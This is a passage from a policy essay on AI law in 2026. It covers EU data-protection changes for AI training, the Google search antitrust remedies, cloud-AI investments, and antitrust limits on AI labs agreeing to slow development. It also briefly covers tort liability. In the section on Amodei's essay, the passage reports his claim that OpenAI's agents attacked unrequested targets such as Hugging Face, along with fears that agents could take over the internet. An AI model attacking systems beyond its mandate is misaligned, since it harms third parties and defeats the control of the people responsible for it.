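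Data protection regulators were skeptical. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the narrower definition of personal data. They considered the article on legitimate interest unnecessary because the EDPB had already said developers could sometimes rely on that legal basis. They were more open to an exception for sensitive data that developers collect by accident, but wanted tighter limits.

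Campaigners objected more strongly. Max Schrems, who founded noyb, warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). This overstates the Commission's proposal, since a developer could still fail the balancing test. But he has reason to worry about how regulators would apply that test once legislators had named AI development as a suitable purpose.

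In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon instead attacks the economic argument. He argues that companies invest in markets with clear and dependable rules, and that most of the proposal would work against its own aims. By that standard, the vague legitimate-interest test is also a problem, so his argument supports clearer rules more than it supports leaving the GDPR as it is.

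The national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they would keep the existing definition of personal data. They would also keep an article on AI and legitimate interest, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) says would write a legally disputed practice into law. The group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result "digital expropriation".

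None of this had become law by early December 2026. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the groups in Parliament were still far apart in October. The part of the package that postponed duties under the EU's AI Act passed separately and took effect in July.

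### Relief by interpretation and relief by amendment

So far, developers in Europe have won relief only through interpretation of existing law. The Cologne court applied that law to Meta's particular plan, which covered public posts by adults and allowed users to object. A developer that scraped the web without offering an opt-out could lose under the same test, and the Court of Justice could still reject the Cologne court's reading of the rules on sensitive data.

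An amendment would apply across the EU and to companies that have no relationship with the people whose data they use. It would give developers more certainty, but it would also remove some of the pressure that led Meta to improve its safeguards while it was unsure that the training was lawful. Legislators, however, can attach conditions that a court cannot create, such as giving everyone an unconditional right to object.

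Even if the EU amended its privacy law to make an exception for AI, opponents could ask the Court of Justice to strike the amendment down. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to the protection of personal data, and in 2014 the court struck down a directive on storing phone and internet records partly because it violated that right.

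## Has competition with China or the arrival of AI softened the treatment of dominant firms?

Dominant companies usually encounter antitrust law as defendants, and a court that rules against one can order it to sell part of its business. Large technology companies have resisted such orders with two arguments. The national-champion argument, a version of the race argument, is that the United States needs to keep its biggest companies intact to compete with China. The other is that AI is changing markets so fast that court-ordered remedies are unnecessary or harmful.

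Companies tend to cite both competition with China and the arrival of AI, but only the argument about AI is mainly about the market. A judge can check whether people are leaving a search engine for a chatbot, but would find it much harder to determine whether a smaller Google would weaken the country. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court said that an industry should take arguments about its special circumstances to Congress. Judges do have more room to consider the public interest when choosing a remedy than when deciding whether a company broke the law.

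### From telephones to Facebook

The national-champion argument predates the rivalry with China. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its suit to break up AT&T, because the military relied on the company's telephone network. The department continued the case, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

Facebook revived the argument in the late 2010s. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone proposed it. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said on television that China was not going to break up its own technology companies.

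The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook anyway in 2020, seeking to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The company, by then called Meta, won in November 2025. The judge found that the FTC had not proved a current monopoly, largely because the evidence showed Meta competing for users' time with YouTube and the Chinese-owned TikTok.

### What the government wanted from Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine, including more than $26 billion in 2021. The contracts kept rivals from getting the volume of searches they needed to improve.

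That November the Justice Department and a group of states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop nearly all payments for search defaults, share data with competitors and sell its investments in AI companies. Under their proposal, Google might also have to sell the Android operating system if competition did not recover.

Google raised its objections with the new Trump administration early in 2025. A spokesperson said the company was concerned that the proposals "would harm the American economy and national security", according to a Reuters report in China Daily. In a revised proposal on March 7, the government still wanted Google to sell Chrome but no longer asked it to sell its AI investments, only to give notice of new ones. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) attributes the change to evidence that banning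 such investments could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that the revised proposal would let Google keep its stake in Anthropic.

This was real relief for Google, and the government gave a reason specific to AI. The decision is fairly easy to defend, because a forced sale could have hurt the start-ups Google funds as well as Google itself. The government did not cite national security, and it refused what Google had most wanted.

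Google made both arguments in April, shortly before the remedies hearing, in *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership*. The article describes a "fiercely competitive global race with China", warns that separating Chrome from Google's security systems could create national security risks, and calls the lawsuit "backwards-looking" now that ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek are thriving.

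### What Judge Mehta decided

Mehta announced his decision on September 2, 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

| Proposal | Decision | Role of AI in his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chrome | Refused | None |
| Ban payments for defaults | Refused for now | A further reason for caution |
| Give notice of AI investments | Refused | None |
| Ban Google from favoring its own products | Refused | AI rivals favor theirs too |
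| Ban exclusive contracts | Granted | Extended to Google's AI products |
| Share search data with competitors | Granted in part | Extended to AI companies |

Mehta based his decision to leave Chrome with Google on ordinary antitrust law. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law. A 2001 appeals court ruling, which overturned an order to break up Microsoft, requires especially clear evidence that illegal conduct caused a company's dominance before a judge can divide it. Mehta thought Google's quality and investment had also played an important part in its dominance. More than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, and even the government's economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

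China was not among these reasons. One part of Google's security argument had some influence after witnesses presented it as an engineering claim. They testified that Chrome depends on Google's infrastructure, and Mehta was highly skeptical that a new owner could avoid making the browser worse. Chrome's general manager had warned that it would regress "in quality and security".

Mehta would probably have refused the Chrome sale even if ChatGPT had never existed. American judges were already reluctant to break up technology companies, and still are. Judge Leonie Brinkema also found Google to be an illegal monopolist, in advertising technology, but declined to break up that business in an order made public in September 2026. Federal agencies have now failed in all three such efforts, by the count in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google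 Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that both judges found Google had broken the law and then let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons". He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

### AI made the remedy both broader and softer

At the 2023 trial, no witness called AI chatbots a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 hearing, Mehta had some evidence that they were. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. He thought AI companies, unlike other search engines, had a chance to compete with Google. OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion, and Google estimated that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for Google's Gemini app.

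Other evidence suggested that AI had done little to weaken Google's position in search. Google's American search volume had grown by 1.5 to 2% since the company began putting AI-written summaries above its links. Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine, but no new distributor had made Bing the default. Mehta concluded that AI had improved search but had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics".

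Google argued that its AI competitors should get nothing from the remedy because chatbots were not part of the markets in the case. Mehta disagreed because chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines and often need search results to do it. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its results, and Google had declined. Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could receive Google's search data. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, have a plan to compete in or with search, and pose no risk to national security. The remedy also bars Google from signing exclusive contracts for its Gemini app like those it had signed for search.

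AI did, however, help Google avoid a ban on paying for default placement. Mehta accepted that ending the payments could open the market, but he refused mainly because distributors would lose money and consumers might then face higher phone prices and less innovation. The developer of the Firefox browser feared going out of business. Mehta added that continued payments were "more palatable" than before, because investors were investing heavily in AI companies that might outbid Google for defaults. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

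A judge may properly weigh evidence that customers have alternatives. According to the leading antitrust treatise, which Mehta cites, aggressive measures are unnecessary when new technology makes the old system obsolete. But Mehta had just found that this had not happened in search. He wrote that the investment gave him "hope" that Google would not simply outbid its rivals, which is much weaker than finding that it would not. He also advised caution before disadvantaging Google in the AI market. That comes close to leniency, since he had already held that Google's search revenue was partly a fruit of its illegal conduct.

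Judge Mehta's treatment of Google's own products has a similar weakness. The government wanted to stop Google from using Android and Chrome to favor its search engine and its AI. Mehta refused, first because he had never found this conduct illegal, which was a sound reason. He also said a ban would "hobble" Google, because Meta puts its AI in Instagram and Perplexity puts its own in a new browser. This second reason is weaker because antitrust law often forbids a monopolist from doing what a small company may do, and about 20% of American searches go through Chrome's default setting.

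### The appeals

Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025, and both sides appealed in early 2026. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case. It says Apple and Firefox's developer "sensibly chose" the best search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

The government wants another chance to win the payment ban. It argues that Mehta never determined whether effective relief required one, and that "a competitive window may close" if Google can keep using its monopoly profits (MLex (2026)). If AI opened that window, the speed of change is a reason to act sooner, the opposite of Google's conclusion. The states say that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

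Both sides asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its final brief on October 21, and it had not ruled by early December.

### Investments that were not quite mergers

The Google case began with conduct that predates modern chatbots, but the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers gave authorities a problem that arose from AI. A cloud company would invest billions of dollars in a developer without buying it, and the developer would spend much of the money renting the investor's computers. Lim writes in *Polyphonic AI Regulation* that the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Google and Anthropic could point toward a market with only two or a few leading developers.

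The FTC's staff published a report on these two partnerships, and on Amazon's with Anthropic, in January 2025. It found that the cloud companies had received various combinations of the following:

- equity and a share of revenue;
- rights to be consulted and, in some cases, some control over the developer;
- exclusivity terms;
- commitments by the developer to buy cloud services;
- access to models and to confidential technical and business information.

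The FTC's staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other start-ups to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the developers to switch to another cloud company. But the FTC was using its power to study an industry, not prosecuting anyone, and the report did not say whether the deals were legal.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did have to decide whether one of the partnerships was a merger. It began examining Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, just after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control, and a move from one to the next can count as a new merger:

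1. Material influence over a company's policy.
2. De facto control of its policy, without a majority of the votes.
3. A controlling interest, which usually means a majority.

The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. There was therefore no recent merger to investigate, and the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public. It cautioned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

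Ordinary jurisdictional rules explain this result better than the deal's novelty does. The CMA had also closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic on jurisdictional grounds. But an unusual structure did not always put a deal outside its jurisdiction. In 2024 the CMA held that Microsoft had carried out a merger when it hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and licensed its technology without buying the company. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

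Politics may also have had some influence. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The legal reasoning on OpenAI is plausible on its own, but the CMA took 14 months to reach it, which leaves room to suspect political influence.

Jurisdiction does less to explain why American regulators haven't challenged these investments. US merger law covers purchases of part of a company's stock, and it has no four-month limit. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company DuPont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought about 40 years earlier. The FTC could sue if it thought Microsoft's or Amazon's investment harmed competition, but it may lack the evidence or may have chosen to wait.

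### Does a country need its giants?

Defenders of large companies can point out that frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, which search or cloud profits can pay for. Google also funded research that others benefited from. In 2017 its researchers published the design for the transformer, which nearly all modern language models are based on. A government may also want a few companies big enough to protect important systems from foreign hackers.

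The same history shows why size is not enough. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to make the first hugely popular chatbot, and Google released its own a few months later. In search, Google had contracts that made it the default, and Mehta found that they discouraged other companies from investing. Lim notes that DeepSeek used second-tier chips to build a model that beat Meta's best on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. That result supports Google's claim that AI is competitive but undermines the claim that only a very large company can keep up.

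The national-champion argument also treats harm to Google as harm to the United States, but most of the companies likely to benefit from Google's search data are American. If the data helps OpenAI or Anthropic more than sharing it hurts Google, the remedy makes the country stronger in AI.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that British industries innovated most at intermediate levels of competition, which suggests that more competition does not always mean more innovation. This is a reason to be careful when acting against companies that already compete closely, but it does not justify leniency in the search market, which Mehta described as frozen for more than a decade.

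The closest precedent for Mehta's remedy may be a 1956 settlement that required AT&T's Bell System to license its existing patents to American companies for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that innovation based on the patents rose for many years, driven mainly by young and small companies, but only outside telecommunications. In telecommunications, Bell still controlled the equipment market, and the free patents made little difference. Google likewise has to share some of its data but can still pay to be the default search engine.

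## Should AI companies be exempt from antitrust law to slow development together?

Antitrust law also limits agreements between rivals, and in 2026 some AI developers wanted to agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies coordinate their pace so that safety work could keep up. The proposal led to a dispute over the safety argument for an exemption, which is that competition law may stop companies from taking precautions together that none would take alone.

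### How the law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means that they condemn them without considering any justification. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and, ordinarily, agreeing to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason:

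1. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can reply that the defendants could get the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

Suppose a developer discovers that a series of questions gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. It sends the questions and its test results to a rival, which finds the same flaw in its own model and fixes it. Each company still decides for itself when to release its next model, so a court would apply the rule of reason and probably allow the exchange.

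Suppose two AI companies agree not to release a new model before June. Customers who might have had a better model in March have to wait, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output and hold it illegal per se. An agreement to release only models that pass a shared safety test is harder to classify, because it sets no date but can still delay a release.

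Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal pause agreement risks being treated as illegal per se. He quotes a 1984 Supreme Court ruling on televised college football, which says that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output automatically. The Court made an exception in that case because college sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules, but the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had limited the broadcasts, still lost under the rule of reason. AI developers would find it harder to get the same exception, since they already make their products without any such agreement.

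The government has previously sued companies for allegedly agreeing to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay pollution controls, partly through a joint research program. The companies settled that year without admitting to a conspiracy, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied.

### Why safety is a poor defense

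Even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to address *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. The Court called the engineers' defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court left room for ethical rules that promote competition. A standard that helped buyers tell a well-designed bridge from a bad one might qualify, since engineers could then compete on quality. But the Court would not consider whether competition itself was too dangerous for an industry. Amodei's argument is close to the one the Court rejected. He wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse.

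Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI developers because the possible harms are catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from them. The second point doesn't distinguish the cases very well, because most people who drive over a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The potential scale of the harm does differ, but the Court's reasoning didn't depend on how many people a bad bridge might kill.

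### The bill that came before the request

In July 2026, before Amodei published his essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Schiff's office presented the bill mainly as a response to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). Banks argued that the AI race was one "America can't afford to lose" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026)).

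The bill contains two exemptions. The first would let American companies share information or help each other with defined security risks, such as stolen models, biological weapons and AI that escapes human control. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, although the senators who wrote the bill wanted to stay ahead of China. Banks's office called the bill a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor for sharing threat information and coordinating defenses, which describes the first exemption much better than the second.

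The second exemption has real conditions:

- Companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they start, naming the risk and the restriction.
- Reducing the risk must be their only substantial purpose, and if someone sues, they have to prove it.
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the overall risk, which might happen if it let a more careless developer take the lead.

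But the companies would not need the Justice Department's approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long an agreement could last. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The bill states that its permission to share information does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it includes no such statement for agreements to delay AI. The single-purpose requirement would probably exclude such conduct anyway, but a bill this sensitive should exclude it explicitly.

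Supporters also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill. The Congressional Record for July 13, 2026 lists a defense bill amendment from Schiff and Banks, probably this proposal, but shows only that they submitted it. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate bill after its introduction on July 23.

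### What happened in September and October

Others had suggested slowing down before Amodei did. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of his company, said that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Over the summer more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI (The AI Daily Brief). In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

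In his essay, published eight days later, Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

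Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied two days later that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

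On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's view when he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and he said he was giving his personal opinion and the president would set the policy.

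In October the administration went further and called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejected an exemption from liability.

### Who asked for what

| Who | What they wanted | Antitrust relief they sought |
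|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the summer statement | International work on ways to pace AI | None |
| Schiff and Banks | Joint defense against security risks | Exemptions for sharing information and, after notice, for delaying AI |
| Amodei | Shared standards and limits on pace | A narrow waiver for certain safety conversations |
| Altman | Cooperation without waiting for Congress | None |
| AI companies, according to Law360 | A coordinated slowdown | A broad exemption |

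The last three rows are hard to reconcile. Godoy reported that Amodei wanted antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace, which is much more than permission to talk. Amodei's essay partly supports both descriptions, because the waiver he mentioned was narrow but the plan it served included limits on progress. A waiver covering only conversations would not protect companies that then agreed on such limits.

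Law360 refers to companies approaching Congress and regulators, so the companies may have asked for more in private than Amodei did in public. Officials may also have described the request as broad because they disliked it. Either way, OpenAI could have believed that its existing talks were lawful and still wanted protection for more ambitious coordination, so Altman's refusal to wait doesn't show that it thought every kind of coordination was legal.

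### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers filed a proposed class action in federal court in Northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are from Florida and California and are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of Section 1. They want an injunction and treble damages, or three times their provable losses.

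The plaintiffs allege a loss because subscriptions are worth less if the models behind them improve more slowly. They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). This concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

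Stan reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, rather than the secret emails or cooperative former employees that antitrust plaintiffs usually look for, and describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay is allegedly the offer and Altman's response the acceptance. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't need to.

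In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging that companies conspired must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior. An executive who praises a rival's proposal has not necessarily promised to follow it. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it confirms that companies were working together, but they may have been discussing how to test models rather than how fast to improve them. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. Musk had responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, but so did many people who do not run AI companies, and Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI in the statement that Stan describes.

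Damages would also be difficult to prove. A subscriber would have to show how much better the chatbot would have been without the agreement, and how much more it would have been worth.

The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky, and the companies' decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. The request proves little, because a careful company asks about the law before it acts. If judges treated such requests as admissions of guilt, companies would stop making them in public. Companies that ask Congress for a copyright exception also risk having the request used against them.

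The case was still at the complaint stage, and no judge had certified a class, when Levine (2026) last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* on October 3.

### The case for a waiver

A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals that don't, and one of them builds the dangerous model anyway. The Anthropic Institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". If the new leader is less careful, the pause could make things worse. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

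He also describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for a more targeted kind of pause:

1. Evaluators test leading models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and other developers are notified.
3. The others pause work on similar models while researchers investigate.
4. Everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but each has little reason to trust that the others will stop. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as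 firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove a conspiracy.

Companies have good reasons to fear a lawsuit, even one they might win. Antitrust cases take years, and any one defendant can owe the whole group's damages. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this risk may deter even clearly useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. *Buist* makes the fear more credible, since a public proposal prompted that lawsuit in less than a week.

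There is less evidence that the fear has stopped useful conversations. According to Lehane, three of the largest developers had been working together for weeks without an exemption. Company lawyers may have blocked other, more valuable talks, but outsiders would not know about them. Anthropic could strengthen its case by describing a specific conversation its lawyers blocked.

### The case against

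An agreement to slow down would suit a company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Amodei argued that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Cartels are attractive for the same reason, since their members can save effort without losing customers to each other.

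He is probably sincere about the danger, and Karpf grants that he may be. But insincere companies could also use the exemption, and courts would have trouble telling them from sincere ones. A laboratory that is short of computing power or behind schedule would have a strong incentive to claim to have found a safety problem in a rival's next model.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when the investor Gavin Baker and others accused Anthropic of using regulation to protect itself. He said the company tried "very hard" to make proposals that would slow the frontier companies down (Fortune (2026)). That is a fair defense of regulations with lighter duties for small companies, but it is less convincing for an agreement among the leading companies, because a leader can slow down and keep its lead if its closest rivals slow down too.

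The cartel theory has its own weakness, because an agreement among four American companies would not bind Meta, a new start-up or anyone in China, and these outsiders could catch up while the four waited. Cartels tend to collapse when outsiders can easily enter the market. This weakness applies less to Ferguson's objection, because he was most worried about an exemption combined with regulations that keep outsiders out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request a "ruse", but they still want structured safety talks to go ahead until Washington offers real leadership.

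Government regulation would deal with both problems. A law that limited how fast companies could develop dangerous capabilities would bind the outsiders as well, at least in the United States. Legislators would debate it in public, and a company that thought the limit was wrong could challenge it in court. Karpf's main complaint is that the industry would otherwise police itself.

A waiver that protected an agreement to slow down would also need an act of Congress, so supporters can't justify it by saying that Congress is slow and Amodei's deadline was 6 to 12 months. If Congress has time for only one AI bill, a waiver is a poor choice because it would permit the companies to be careful without requiring it.

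### What antitrust experts thought

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from antitrust experts it had chosen from across the political spectrum. The Chamber asked them whether existing law could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from illegal restraints of trade, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

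Their reasons varied. One pointed to a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies could easily amend guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate AI developers directly. At least one would accept an exemption, and warned of a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated explicitly without an exemption or guidance.

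The question combined guidance and an exemption in one option, although guidance only explains how the agencies read the law, while an exemption changes it. The experts' preference makes sense for exchanging test results, where the law is already fairly favorable and companies mostly need reassurance. Guidance would do much less for an agreement to slow down, because the agencies cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*, as one of the experts came close to saying, and their guidance would not stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*.

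### Asking the Justice Department first

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer such requests within seven days, and in April 2020 it approved cooperation among medical distributors working with the government to supply protective equipment.

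The procedure covers only future conduct, so OpenAI could not use it to clear the talks it had already held. The department can also reverse its position later, and its letter doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. A letter would still be useful to a judge as evidence that the companies had disclosed their plan. The facts in it would also be public, unlike the notices under the Schiff–Banks bill.

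General guidance would reach more companies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare in March 2026 that new guidance confirm that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason. He later wanted the guidance to cover some pauses as well, but not to give AI laboratories a general exemption.

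### Writing a standard

Companies can also work through a standards body, which publishes technical rules for an industry. A 2004 law directs courts to judge these bodies' standard-setting under the rule of reason, and limits their liability to ordinary instead of treble damages if they have notified the government. The law does not extend these protections to the companies that take part.

In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against a maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The company and other steel conduit makers had wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, and they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic. The proposal to allow it lost by four votes, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit sued the company.

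A standards body for AI could avoid much of the antitrust risk by including independent researchers and customers, and by writing tests instead of release schedules. For example, a standard could tell developers how to check whether a model can help make a virus, and each developer could release its model as soon as it passed. But if the leading companies designed a test so that nobody could pass it before June, that would amount to agreeing on a release date.

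### Following a government order

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross a specified threshold. Companies that obey the same binding law are not conspiring by doing so. Encouragement from an official does not give them the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known and approved. The state legislators who in September urged AI laboratories to work together therefore gave them no protection.

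The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to help meet a threat to national defense, and it gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 for medical supplies. It has mostly helped companies increase production, so using it to slow AI development would be new, and someone would probably challenge it. But unlike the Schiff–Banks bill, it requires official approval and supervision.

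Amodei has also moved toward a larger role for government. He proposed binding regulation in a June essay, but in September he described the second step of his plan as coordination among companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes the same step as governments and industry working together, and outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies would not need an antitrust waiver to obey those limits.

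## Have AI companies been shielded from liability for harm?

An antitrust waiver would protect AI companies from suits over their agreements with each other, but not from tort suits by people their models injure. AI companies have also sought relief from tort law. By early December 2026 they had won very little, although courts had yet to answer some of the most important questions.

### How tort law applies to a chatbot

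Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether two of her medicines are safe to take together. It wrongly tells her that they are, and she ends up in the hospital. To win a negligence suit against the developer, she has to prove four things:

1. Duty. The developer owed her reasonable care.
2. Breach. It did not take that care, perhaps because it never tested the model's medical answers.
3. Causation. She would have been fine if the developer had been careful, and a careful developer could have foreseen this kind of injury.
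4. Damage. She suffered a real loss, such as the hospital bill.

In a product liability suit, a plaintiff would focus on the chatbot rather than the developer's conduct. She might show that the company could reasonably have used a safer design, or that it gave no adequate warning. For some defects, a court can hold even a careful manufacturer liable.

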